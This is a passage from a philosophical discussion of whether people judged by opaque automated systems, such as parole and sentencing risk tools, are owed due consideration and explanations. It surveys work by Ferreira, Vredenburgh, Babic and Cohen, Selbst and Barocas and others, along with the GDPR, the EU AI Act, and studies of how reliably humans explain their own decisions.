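Ignorance of the rules can breach an evidential duty, as in the case of Aloysius, where the official does not know how reliable the system is for this person. Real systems have been unreliable for much larger groups. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions*, researchers developed dosing formulas for the blood thinner warfarin mostly from studies in which over 95 per cent of patients had white European ancestry, and the formulas gave black patients too low a dose. A recent study of a score that ranks patients for liver transplants found that women were 19 per cent more likely to die waiting than men with the same score.

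A defender of opaque systems could say that all evidence of reliability comes from groups, so nobody ever knows how reliable a method is for one individual. This is true, but an official who knows the rules can at least ask whether anything about this person makes those rules unreliable. She does not need a complete theory of why the system works to do this. Similarly, a doctor can prescribe paracetamol without knowing exactly how it relieves pain, provided she knows that it is dangerous for some patients with liver disease.

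An official may also breach an evidential duty by using accurate evidence that she has no right to use. Many people think that a court should not hold a defendant's race against him, however predictive it is. The chapter defends a much broader restriction, under which an authority may impose a burden on someone for the public's benefit only if, wherever possible, that person had a fair chance to avoid it by choosing appropriately. For comparison, it adapts an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a city that has to dig up hazardous waste must fence off the site and warn people to stay away. On this view, predictions about what someone will do should rest only on that person's own past actions, and only if the person could have known what might follow from those actions.

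The chapter applies this to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after considering his scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk program whose workings are a trade secret. The company's public materials list factors such as school grades, friends with criminal records, and whether a defendant's biological parents raised him. Loomis could see his own answers and the scores, but not how the program combined them. In 2016 the state's supreme court held that this was enough, since outside studies had checked the program's accuracy and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The chapter objects that the judge should give a score no weight if it rests on facts the court should exclude, and that she cannot tell whether it does unless she knows what it rests on.

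This restriction may be too strict. It seems to forbid the parole board from using the sister's letter, since the sister, not the prisoner, offered the room, although a prisoner with no such offer might think that fair. But the argument from due consideration does not depend on this restriction. If there is any evidence that an official must not use, she has to know whether the system uses it. Removing the forbidden fact from the file is often not enough, because other facts, such as an address, can stand in for it.

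An official who knows the rules may still fail in her duties. The Opioid Risk Tool, which the chapter also discusses, is a published questionnaire with ten items. One item, scored only for women, is a history of childhood sexual abuse. The tool's author says he meant it to identify patients who needed closer observation, but some doctors have used it to refuse or withdraw pain treatment. Because the form shows what it counts, those doctors knew, or could easily have known, that they were holding a woman's abuse against her. Their patients have a complaint much like that of the defendant whose judge flipped a coin.

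Practical duties are at stake when a system recommends a decision instead of only forecasting. Any cut-off for refusing parole implies a view about how bad different mistakes are. In the simplest case, a board compares the harm of releasing someone who robs again with the harm of keeping in prison someone who would not have. If it refuses everyone whose risk is above 25 per cent, it treats the first mistake as three times as bad as the second, because at that level of risk there are three prisoners who would not rob for every one who would. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the ratio is nine to one. A system trained to imitate past parole decisions has learned some such ratio, and perhaps different ratios for different kinds of prisoner. An official who accepts its recommendation without knowing them cannot say how much another year of this woman's life counted in the decision.

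If the system only estimates risk and the board sets the cut-off, this last problem mostly disappears. The board would still have to find out whether the estimate is reliable for her and what evidence it is based on.

### Human experts

One objection is that parole boards also rely on psychologists, whose minds they cannot inspect. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan made an influential objection of this kind in 2019. Hill argues against it in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, after setting it out as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

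The account of due consideration gives a reason to reject the second premise. If a psychologist told the board that the woman was a high risk but refused to say why, the board would wrong her by keeping her in prison on his word. The duties belong to whoever relies on the advice, wherever it comes from. So if human experts are as opaque as the worst software, the prisoner has a complaint against the board's reliance on either, and the experts' opacity does not excuse relying on the software.

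Grant and his colleagues can also question the first premise, because knowing someone's rules does not require direct access to his thoughts. The board knows a good deal about how trained psychologists think, so it can be fairly sure that this one has no special rule for people named Aloysius, and it could ask him about anything strange he said. Nobody has comparable background knowledge of a new machine-learning system, whose mistakes may be unlike any that a person would make.

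The success of this second answer depends on how accurately experts can explain their own decisions. Psychologists have found that people often give mistaken accounts of why they decided as they did, so asking an expert may yield only a plausible story. The first answer does not depend on such findings, but it implies that if most human judgement is opaque in the relevant sense, officials breach their duties of consideration all the time. The argument would then give them no reason to replace an opaque program with an equally opaque person.

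### Ferreira on sharing the work of deliberation

In *Inscrutable processes*, the philosopher Marinus Ferreira argues that it is not automatically wrong to follow guidance one cannot understand. He does not discuss Grant and his colleagues, but he gives the fullest case for following such guidance, which they think officials should avoid.

Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity, in which someone follows guidance and understands what justifies it, from mere conformity, in which she knows only what to do. A child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is merely conforming. The instruction works because her parents had the risk of burns in mind when they gave it. Similarly, a bank manager may approve loans on the advice of an algorithm that compares applicants with past borrowers, using details such as customer reviews, although nobody can explain how it combines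 them. If the algorithm sorts applicants correctly often enough, the bank can keep lending to businesses that will repay.

He calls such arrangements divisions of deliberative labour, and thinks society depends on them. Patients without medical degrees follow their doctors' advice. Courts sometimes accept another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning, because they lack the expertise to judge the matter. If people could act only on guidance they understood, they would achieve far less, and nobody could learn a practice by taking part in it before understanding it.

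Ferreira admits that mere conformity is second best. Someone who does not know why guidance is right will struggle to apply it to new cases, and if she has a false idea of why it is right, she will apply it wrongly. The bank manager might notice that good reviews matter and start lending to every popular café. Algorithms can make the same kind of mistake. Some programs for diagnosing skin cancer, like the classifier that looked for snow, learned to look for the ruler that doctors more often place next to a cancerous growth. Ferreira therefore wants people to judge inscrutable processes by their results, and says that no other measure is available.

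Ferreira's argument is about the agency of the person who follows the guidance. The child and the patient follow guidance meant to help them, but when a parole board follows guidance, the prisoner bears the consequences. The board, like a gambler, may be sensible to rely on a system with a good record, yet still fail to give the prisoner what it owes her. Ferreira also assumes from the start that the process succeeds and that its ends are justified. In Aloysius's case, the judge does not know whether it succeeds.

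Still, Ferreira's idea of shared deliberation makes it harder to derive a claim to a particular kind of judge, because perhaps a whole institution can give due consideration. Statisticians could check the system's reliability for different groups, lawyers could decide what evidence it may use, and legislators could settle how to weigh liberty against safety. The official who signs the letter would then need to know only that her colleagues had done their work. She would be merely conforming, but nobody would have neglected the prisoner's claims. This would work only if the statisticians and lawyers could find out the system's rules, so it does not justify using a system that is opaque to everyone.

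The reason a system is opaque matters here. Ferreira distinguishes deliberately secret systems from those too complex for anyone to follow, and defends reliance only on the second kind. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes the usual excuses for secrecy as trade secrets and the fear that people will game the system, and points to limits on how far the people being judged could game even a fully transparent one. An agency that buys a secret program when it could have insisted on seeing the rules has a poor excuse for not knowing them. If no one could follow the rules, the agency has to defend using such a system for parole at all.

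Ferreira makes one exception that matters for the claim. In some practices, reliable results are not enough because the participants' understanding is part of the aim. He mentions education, and notes that some writers have seriously argued the same about legal judgements, though he does not argue for this himself. If they are right, mere conformity is not enough in court.

### Justification without explanation

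In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) challenge the demand for transparency on different grounds. They argue that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification, but not to an explanation of how the system works. On their view, people can trust a model that nobody understands if it is reliable and there is an acceptable moral justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They would condemn the coin-flipping judge, as Grant and his colleagues do, since they think it would usually be wrong to allocate scarce organs at random, though perhaps not vaccines in an emergency.

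To show that understanding a program is not enough to trust it, they imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates organs on sensible grounds, except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. Nobody who knew about this rule would trust the program. But people can object to the rule only because they know about it. If the program were opaque, patients with red sports cars would fare slightly worse than they should, and an audit of the results would miss this unless it recorded which cars patients drove.

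Babic and colleagues also suggest that we may want to keep race and religion out of such decisions whatever the consequences. We cannot tell from results alone whether a system has ignored them, since two groups may fare equally well even though the system used race in some cases. So their own standard sometimes requires knowing the rules. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because both think an official must be able to defend her decision to the person affected, and neither thinks she has to understand the mathematics.

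Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an automated decision, because the explanation would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They also think it is unjustified to demand more of automated decisions than of comparable policies. These objections largely don't apply to due consideration, since an official can give it without explaining anything and owes it whether or not she uses a machine.

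They concede that occasionally only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Aloysius is one of these cases. If duties of consideration existed only to prevent mistakes, the rarity of these cases would count heavily against requiring officials to know the rules in every case. Grant and his colleagues can answer that the judge owes each defendant consideration before she knows which ones the system has misjudged, so a judge who flips a coin wrongs even the defendants for whom it gives the right verdict.

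### What the argument would need to support the claim

The argument allows officials to use machines. Suppose a board member knows every rule in the clerk's points form, has checked how well it predicts for women with early convictions, and has decided that its cut-off is fair. She notices that the form has no line for the sister's letter, so she reads the letter herself and weighs it. She has probably given the prisoner due consideration, although the form understands nothing. Using the form without her might not give the prisoner due consideration, even though the form is transparent, because it leaves out evidence that the board ought to consider.

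The claim could also be satisfied where due consideration is in doubt. A machine might grasp every moral reason in the prisoner's file and sincerely explain its decision, even though no human can state the rules it follows. The prisoner would then have been judged by the kind of agent the claim requires, but the agency that put the machine in charge may still have failed her unless it could check that the machine's explanations were true.

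To support the claim, the argument needs a further premise, that nobody can respond appropriately to the prisoner's moral claims without grasping the moral reasons in her case. The best support for this premise is that no set of rules foresees every case. But this makes understanding valuable as a means of noticing exceptions. If a system without understanding noticed them just as well, the premise would lose its support, and the better decision argument would apply again.

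A supporter could instead hold that considering somebody requires understanding. A board member who discounts a childhood conviction only because the handbook tells her to has processed the prisoner's case correctly, but it is natural to say she has not really considered it. Susienka partly shares this view, requiring that someone appreciate what is at stake for this particular person. But a defender of shared deliberation will reply that the people who wrote the handbook did the considering, and the ordinary usage of "consider" cannot settle whether they did enough.

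Even with this premise, the argument would support only the claim to a judge who can grasp moral reasons, not to one who can also explain them. The judge who grasps every reason but can say only that it felt too soon has weighed the evidence properly and given the prisoner's freedom its due weight. Due consideration requires nothing more of him, so her complaint that he never told her why needs a separate argument.

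## What counts as a sufficient explanation

When the prisoner asks why the board refused her, she may want to know how the refusal came about or why she should accept it. The clerk can answer the first question by taking her through the form. To answer the second, somebody has to defend keeping her in prison.

Cox distinguishes explanation-as-description from explanation-as-justification. In her view, people who object that machine judges fail to explain their decisions want an aligned explanation, in which the description and the justification match.

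Suppose again that the board member refused the woman because she would not look at him, but told her it was because of the fight and her lack of work. If she finds a job and keeps out of trouble, he may still refuse her next year. A prisoner with the same record who looked him in the eye may already have been released. She also cannot appeal against the real reason, because she does not know it. Cox thinks worries like these motivate the demand for alignment.

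### Inscrutable and nonintuitive rules

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two ways machine learning can break alignment. A system is inscrutable if its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them, even with full access. It is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot see why the facts it relies on should matter.

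When a parole system is inscrutable, the board can't describe how the system reached its result, so it has nothing to compare its justification with. The board may write that it refused a prisoner because of a fight, but nobody can check whether the fight affected the result. When a system is nonintuitive, the board can describe how it works but can't justify the result. Suppose engineers find that the system adds two points for anyone who fills in the application in capital letters, because such prisoners have reoffended more often. The board can tell the prisoner exactly what happened, but it can only ask her to trust that using capital letters is correlated with something that matters.

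Selbst and Barocas argue that people who ask for an explanation of a rule usually rely on intuition, without noticing, to judge the rule once it has been described. If a lender says that it counts income, most people can see why, so they ask nothing more. Intuition works well on rules that are plainly sensible or outrageous. It is little help with rules that are "simply strange", yet machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns that nobody would have thought of. For strange rules, Selbst and Barocas recommend looking at how developers built the system. Records of the options the developers rejected and the constraints they worked under would let other people judge whether they took enough care.

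In parole cases, intuition can also lead people to accept too much. Everyone can see why an early conviction might predict another robbery, so people can easily accept a line for early convictions on the form and overlook the moral question of whether a child's offence should count against a parole applicant. The developers' records would not settle that question either, because they would explain only why the form has the line, like the designers' reasons that Huq relied on.

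### Reasons as commitments

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Giving Reasons* (1995), pointed out that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the board member refuses the woman because she has no work arranged, his reason applies to everyone who comes before him without work. By giving it, he commits himself to counting the same fact against the next applicant. Schauer thought such commitments could give way to other considerations. If the next applicant is a man of sixty-eight with a pension, the board member can release him but then owes some account of the difference. This helps explain why officials sometimes prefer to give no reasons, since a board that writes only "refused" remains free to decide the next case however it likes.

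The clerk's form is more consistent than any board member, because it gives everyone without work the same points. But a commitment to a reason also lets other people challenge the decision. If the board member released someone last month who had no work either, the prisoner can point this out, and the board member has to explain the difference or admit a mistake. An agency could make the same kind of commitment by publishing the points it assigns and answering complaints about them, so the person who stands by a reason need not be the one who made the decision.

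Working out how far a reason extends requires some understanding of it. The man with the pension would get points on the form because he has no work. Someone who sees that work matters partly because it provides an honest income will also see that a pension provides one. The abilities Hills describes, to draw similar conclusions from similar reasons, are therefore useful for keeping the commitments Schauer describes as well as for reaching the first decision. This supports having people with moral understanding somewhere in the system, perhaps on an appeal panel, but it does not yet show that the prisoner's own judge must have it.

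### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people can do with an explanation. One of her examples is Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher in Washington, D.C., whose colleagues lost their jobs partly because of a complex, secret model for evaluating teachers. Bax asked how anyone who could not explain a measure could justify judging people by it.

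The interest at stake is informed self-advocacy, Vredenburgh's term for the abilities that let people represent their interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. People need a say in the rules, the ability to plan their lives to meet those rules, and a way to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. A prisoner seeking parole, for example, might want to argue for changing the weight given to childhood convictions, find work before her next hearing, or show that the board has confused her with another woman.

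Following T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats rights as limits on the discretion of people with power. A proposed limit has to meet three conditions to count as a right:

1. It protects a morally weighty interest that many people have and that is under threat.
2. It is necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its cost is tolerable, meaning that no one affected could reasonably reject it.

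She thinks the interest is weighty enough in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, and prisons are clearly among them. Officials in these institutions know more than the people below them and can impose rules on them, so someone who cannot find out the rules is at the officials' mercy.

She then asks which kind of explanation would protect the interest. An intentional explanation gives the reasons that motivated the decision-maker. A causal explanation gives the causes of an outcome, which may not be anyone's reasons. A normative explanation gives the considerations that count in favour of a decision. On her view, institutions owe people normative explanations that state the relevant rule and the main reasons for the rule or for thinking it applies. They also owe causal explanations of what people generally have to do to get the result they want, but they do not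 usually owe intentional explanations.

Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfairness. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs that involved personality tests and got none of them. A friend told him his result was "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants do not have a father who could do this, and would not know what to make of a red result unless someone explained why employers thought the test mattered. Vredenburgh therefore also wants people to have free experts and advocates, as welfare claimants sometimes have caseworkers.

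She leaves out motives because people can often correct mistakes without knowing the motives behind them. An Australian system for detecting welfare debts assumed that people earned their yearly income at an even rate. It sent false debt notices to people with seasonal work, who had earned little or nothing in some fortnights. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without knowing anything more about how the system had handled their own files.

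Suppose the parole agency gives the prisoner everything on this list. It publishes the points and the reasons for them, and it tells her that prisoners with jobs are less likely to rob again. A free adviser explains why the agency counts early convictions and helps her argue that it counts them too heavily. The adviser grasps the moral reasons and explains them well, but did not decide the case. The prisoner can contest the refusal and plan for next year, but she can still object that nobody who understood her case judged it.

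Vredenburgh could reply that this remaining objection is not about explanation, or that it concerns nothing the prisoner could use. A harder case for her is a man who has lost his last appeal and whose sentence will end before he could have another hearing. He can no longer plan for parole or contest its refusal, although he could still campaign to change the rules. Suppose he has no interest in campaigning. If it would still be wrong not to tell him why he must stay in prison, then explanations matter for something besides their usefulness. The second-person view of respect, on which people are entitled to demand answers from those who hold power over them, would explain why withholding the answer is wrong. But someone other than his judge could give him that answer, so this does not show that the judge must have understood his case.

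A judge who satisfies the claim may still fail to protect informed self-advocacy. A wise judge who follows no fixed rules might explain each decision admirably afterwards. Each prisoner would learn why he refused her, but the next would have little idea how to prepare. An institution that owes people both understanding and predictability may have to provide less of one to provide more of the other.

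### Six explanations of one refusal

The differences are easier to see if the prisoner receives several explanations of the same result. Suppose the clerk's form uses these invented points, and the board refuses anyone who scores above 9.

| Fact about the prisoner | Points |
|---|---|
| Serving a sentence for robbery | 3 |
| First conviction before eighteen | 3 |
| Two earlier convictions, at one point each | 2 |
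| Fight in prison | 2 |
| No work arranged | 2 |
| Completed a training course | −1 |
| Total | 11 |

Here are six letters she might get. In the first three, the form decided her case. In the next two, a neural network that nobody can follow decided it, and in the last, a board member did.

1. The bare score: "You scored 11. The board refuses applicants who score above 9."
2. The feature weights: the same letter, with the points table attached.
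3. The smallest change: "If you had had work arranged, you would have scored 9, and the board would have released you."
4. A simplified model of the model: "The system that assessed you is too complex to describe. For prisoners with records like yours, the attached table closely matches its results." The table happens to be the same one.
5. A justification composed afterwards, by an official who has just learned of the network's refusal: "You got into a fight in your third year, and you have no work to go to. The safety of the public outweighs another year of your freedom."
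6. The reasons of a judge who acted on them: "I gave your conviction at fifteen little weight, because you were a child. Your course and your sister's offer of a room count in your favour. But the fight worries me, and without work I think you are too likely to rob somebody. If you find work and stay out of fights, I expect to release you, as I would anyone with your record."

| Explanation | True to the operative reasons? | Morally relevant? | Fits her case? | Open to challenge? | Who stands by it? |
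|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare score | Yes, but nearly empty | No | Only her total | Hardly | The agency, for the cut-off |
| Feature weights | Yes | Gives facts, not why they matter | Only the facts on the form | Facts, sums and weights | The agency, for all applicants |
| Smallest change | Yes, in part | No | Yes | Hardly | The agency, until it changes the points |
| Simplified model | Roughly | Gives facts, not why they matter | Perhaps | Not reliably | Nobody |
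| Later justification | Nobody can tell | Yes | Yes | Only the stated reasons | Perhaps nobody |
| Judge's reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The judge |

The judge's letter passes every test because the example stipulates that he acted on the reasons he wrote down. The prisoner has to take his word for this, but she can check the points table herself. If the fight was between two other women, she can prove it and subtract two points. However, it is harder for her to argue against counting a childhood conviction when she has the table instead of the letter, because the table contains no reason for counting it that she could answer.

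The smallest change is the most practical of the six, but it is selective. Removing the fight would also have brought her down to 9, but whoever wrote the letter chose the change she could still make. The letter also leaves out the robbery and the childhood conviction, which together account for more than half of her total. If the form had given three points for being a Catholic instead of three for an early conviction, a Catholic prisoner with otherwise the same record could have received the same letter, and it would still have been true.

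The table in the fourth letter has the same numbers as the one in the second, but it no longer describes what happened. Suppose the network scores prisoners as the table does, except that the network adds five points for an early conviction and a prison fight together, and nothing for either alone. The prisoner's total is still 11. Another woman is also serving a sentence for robbery. She has three earlier convictions, the first as a child, but she has no work, took no course and never fought. The table gives her 11 as well (3 + 3 + 3 + 2), but her score from the network is 8, so she is released. If the two women compare letters, they will find that the table cannot explain both decisions. The table also misleads the prisoner about her fight. It shows that the fight added two points, but without it her score from the network would have been five points lower.

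The last two letters could have been worded identically, but they differ in whether the considerations in them led to the refusal. This also affects whether anyone is committed to those considerations. If tomorrow the network releases a man who fought in prison and has no work, the same official may write to him about how well he did on his course. A language model's opinion could be like either letter.

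### Are explanations composed afterwards insincere?

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) criticize simplified models of opaque systems in general. They distinguish interpretable systems, such as the clerk's form, from so-called explainable ones, in which a second, simpler model imitates the opaque model. The table in the fourth letter belongs to an explainable system.

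LIME, a popular technique, explains an opaque model's result for one person by imitating that model with a simpler one. It chooses the simple model *g* that minimizes *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the opaque model, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, π gives the most weight to cases close to this person's, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The chosen model imitates the opaque one well near this person but perhaps badly elsewhere. If it imitated the opaque model perfectly everywhere, it could replace it.

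Babic and Cohen illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits students on their test scores and college grades. On data for 150 invented applicants, a simple formula makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. A linear approximation of the network works well for average applicants. But for an applicant with a very high test score of 175, it puts the grade average needed for admission at about 3.0, when the network's threshold is about 3.4. A rejected applicant who relied on the approximation might put her effort in the wrong place and be rejected again.

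Fitting a new imitation to each applicant avoids that error, but two applicants may then receive contradictory explanations. Babic and Cohen compare this to someone who turns a man down for being under six feet tall and is soon dating one who is five foot eight. In Schauer's terms, that person gave the first man a reason without the commitment that goes with it.

They also imagine a court clerk who has to tell a defendant why the judge denied him parole. The clerk notices that everyone the judge released that morning had earned a high-school equivalency certificate, and tells the defendant that he was refused for not having one. The pattern is real, but the clerk has no reason to think the judge cared about it. If everyone released had been wearing a blue T-shirt, the clerk would have dismissed it as a coincidence, but an algorithm that selects only for fit would not have ruled it out.

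Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design", but say they do not mean to treat an algorithm as a person. The insincerity is better attributed to the people who present the imitation as the real reason. The fourth letter says that its table is only a close match, so it is not insincere, as a letter without that statement would be, but it may still mislead the prisoner.

Vredenburgh is more hopeful about simplified models. She includes them among the ways of explaining complex systems that require few resources, and thinks rules can explain and justify decisions even if they are only approximately true. The law-school applicant is a problem for this view because an approximate rule may fail the very person relying on it. But Vredenburgh also says that false explanations are useless or harmful. When the stakes are high and an institution is imposing harms or distributing things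 people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. She may therefore reach much the same result as Babic and Cohen on parole.

The fifth letter is easier to defend, because it justifies the refusal without describing the network. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, whom Babic and Cohen discuss, argues that a bank refusing a loan need only give legitimate reasons that fit the facts, such as a low income, whether or not its algorithm based the decision on them. They also cite another legal scholar, Mathilde Cohen, who argues that the law rarely requires human officials to report what motivated them, as long as they sincerely believe that the reasons they give justify the decision.

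Babic and Cohen reply that someone who asks why a date rejected him wants to know that person's actual reason, not just one of many permissible reasons for rejecting people. That is true of dating, which depends on what one person feels about another, but it is less clearly true of a parole board, which has to show that it is using its power properly. If a mathematician guesses a theorem in a dream and proves it the next day, nobody calls the proof insincere for having played no part in the guess. Similarly, if the official's letter shows that the refusal is right, it may not matter how the network arrived at it.

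The official's letter doesn't rule out release in the way that a proof rules out the theorem's being false. From the same file, a competent official could write a respectable refusal, citing the fight and the lack of work, or an equally respectable letter of release, citing the six years served, the bookkeeping course and the room at her sister's. The official's refusal therefore shows only which result the network had produced. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that when several outcomes are defensible, it matters that somebody weighed the reasons before choosing one.

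An agency could meet this objection by letting the official release the prisoner whenever she finds the case for refusal too weak. Her reasons would then explain why the refusal stands, though not why the network produced it. The prisoner would have something close to an aligned explanation of the final decision, and someone would be committed to that explanation. But the official would have to read the file and weigh everything in it, which is most of the work the agency bought the network to avoid.

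Babic and Cohen want institutions to use interpretable systems where explanations matter, and to openly accept any loss of accuracy. They do not condemn every opaque system. Their later article with Savulescu, which argues for a right to justification without explanation, is consistent with this, because an agency can defend its use of an opaque system without pretending to know how the system reached its output. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, accepts the distinction and applies it by subject. He suggests that many medical systems might reasonably give up some understanding for better performance, but that people need to know why decisions are reached when procedural justice or democratic freedom is at stake. Parole is one of those cases, though an interpretable system would still give the prisoner only the second letter.

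### What the law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people in the EU can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, so its explanation did not match the original rating.

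The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this requirement. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

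A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise such secrets. A company like the one behind COMPAS could therefore not refuse to explain its method simply by calling it secret.

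By this standard, the score alone is not enough, while a clearly presented points table or the smallest change that would have altered the result might be. It is doubtful that a simplified model would be enough, because its rules are not the ones actually applied, and a justification composed afterwards would not be. The Court mainly wanted people to be able to state their views and contest decisions, which is close to the accountability Vredenburgh wants. It did not require the company to explain why anyone's address or age should affect whether she can have a phone. The regulation also does not cover the enforcement of criminal sentences, which has separate EU rules, so the prisoner could not rely directly on this ruling.

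Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask whoever used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The explanation could include some of the human decider's reasons as well as the system's, but the article does not require those reasons to be good. The right applies only to systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used in credit, public benefits and law enforcement, and only where other EU law does not already provide it.

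Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for another. Because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, it is uncertain how much people can use it before those duties begin.

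US federal law requires lenders to give people the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. Under the official commentary on these rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. Selbst and Barocas argue that credit laws of this kind deal almost entirely with inscrutability. An applicant can learn from the notice which facts counted but still have no way to judge whether they should have counted.

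## Whether human judges meet the standard

The board member's letter in the parole example was an aligned explanation only because the example was set up so that he acted on the reasons he wrote down. Real judges may not act on the reasons they give. If they often don't know why they decided as they did, or have good grounds for not saying, the claim may be to something that people cannot provide either.

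### The double standard objection

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics hold opaque software to a standard that people do not meet. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in fields such as law and medicine, even if that made the systems somewhat less accurate. Nobody asks a judge to show how her brain produced a ruling. When people explain a decision, even one they have agonised over for months, they usually pick out the factor that seemed most important and defend it in a few sentences. According to Zerilli and colleagues, such decisions depend heavily on intuition and first impressions, and people often invent their reasons later. The paper quotes a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed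 applicant than for an unshaven one.

Zerilli and colleagues still think people should have some right to an explanation of automated decisions. They want machines to explain their decisions the way people do, by citing beliefs and aims rather than internal workings.

People may also overestimate how well they understand others. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think this is why people worry more about algorithms than about judges or doctors, who do not have to explain every decision.

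The claim itself contains no double standard, because every decider must meet the same requirement and none has to describe its internal mechanism. But if human judges don't meet the requirement either, the claim gives the prisoner no reason to prefer a human board.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply that machines should meet a higher standard, at least sometimes. One of their examples is the Lion Air crash of 2018, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of a Boeing 737 Max, so the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system believed the aircraft was climbing and decided to correct this would leave out what investigators most needed to know, which is that the designers had let the system rely on a single sensor. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can a brain's,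 and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what programs do.

They also doubt that every machine has reasons anyone could state in ordinary terms. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a formula that nobody can restate as a belief about dogs, such as one pixel's value raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by two more terms.

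The aircraft example gives agencies a good reason to examine the software they use, but it does little to help the prisoner, who wants to know why a fight justifies another year in prison. The dog example matters more to her. If a parole system worked like that network, it would have to make up even the modest kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", which infers from the faults of human deciders that machines are superior. They say the argument treats machines as better versions of the same kind of decider, when machines decide in a different way. They add that a risk estimate may distract a judge from the moral question of how much the risk should count, which the estimate doesn't answer. They also see some merit in human inconsistency, since a prejudiced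 judge hears a limited number of cases and may not act on his prejudice in all of them, whereas a biased program applies its bias to everyone.

This last point will not console a prisoner who is assigned the prejudiced judge. The differences between people and machines also do not answer the factual part of the objection, which is that people's explanations of their own decisions are unreliable.

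### Evidence about human explanations

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested this with a magic trick in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They gave 160 volunteers in Sweden a survey on a clipboard asking how far they agreed with various moral statements. When a volunteer turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled away a slip carrying some of the statements. This exposed statements with the opposite meaning next to the volunteer's original ratings. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

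The researchers then asked the volunteers to read out and explain some of their answers, including two reversed ones. Sixty-nine per cent of the volunteers missed at least one of the two reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty-three per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

These volunteers' arguments for the reversed statements cannot have produced their original answers, which went the other way. So a fluent and apparently sincere explanation is weak evidence of why a person made a judgment. But the experiment does not show that the volunteers had no reasons for their first answers. They had also spent only moments on the survey, with nothing at stake. A judge who has heard witnesses and kept notes would be harder to mislead about which side she had favoured, but perhaps no harder to mislead about her reasons for favouring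 it.

Moral dumbfounding is the opposite failure: people run out of reasons but keep their judgement. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 American students about stories written to be offensive but harmless. In the best-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students called this wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both. Many gave up their reasons, could find no others, and still said it was wrong. Haidt took this as evidence that such judgements come from intuition and that people mostly use reasoning to defend them.

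Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this reading in 2015. They found that people tended not to believe the story's assurances. A reader who thinks the siblings ran a serious risk of hurting each other has a reason to condemn them, whatever the interviewer says. When the researchers counted such reasons, along with the belief that breaking a social norm can itself be wrong, hardly any of the 53 participants were truly dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that many people who accept such a reason when a researcher offers it neither mention it unprompted nor apply it consistently to other cases.

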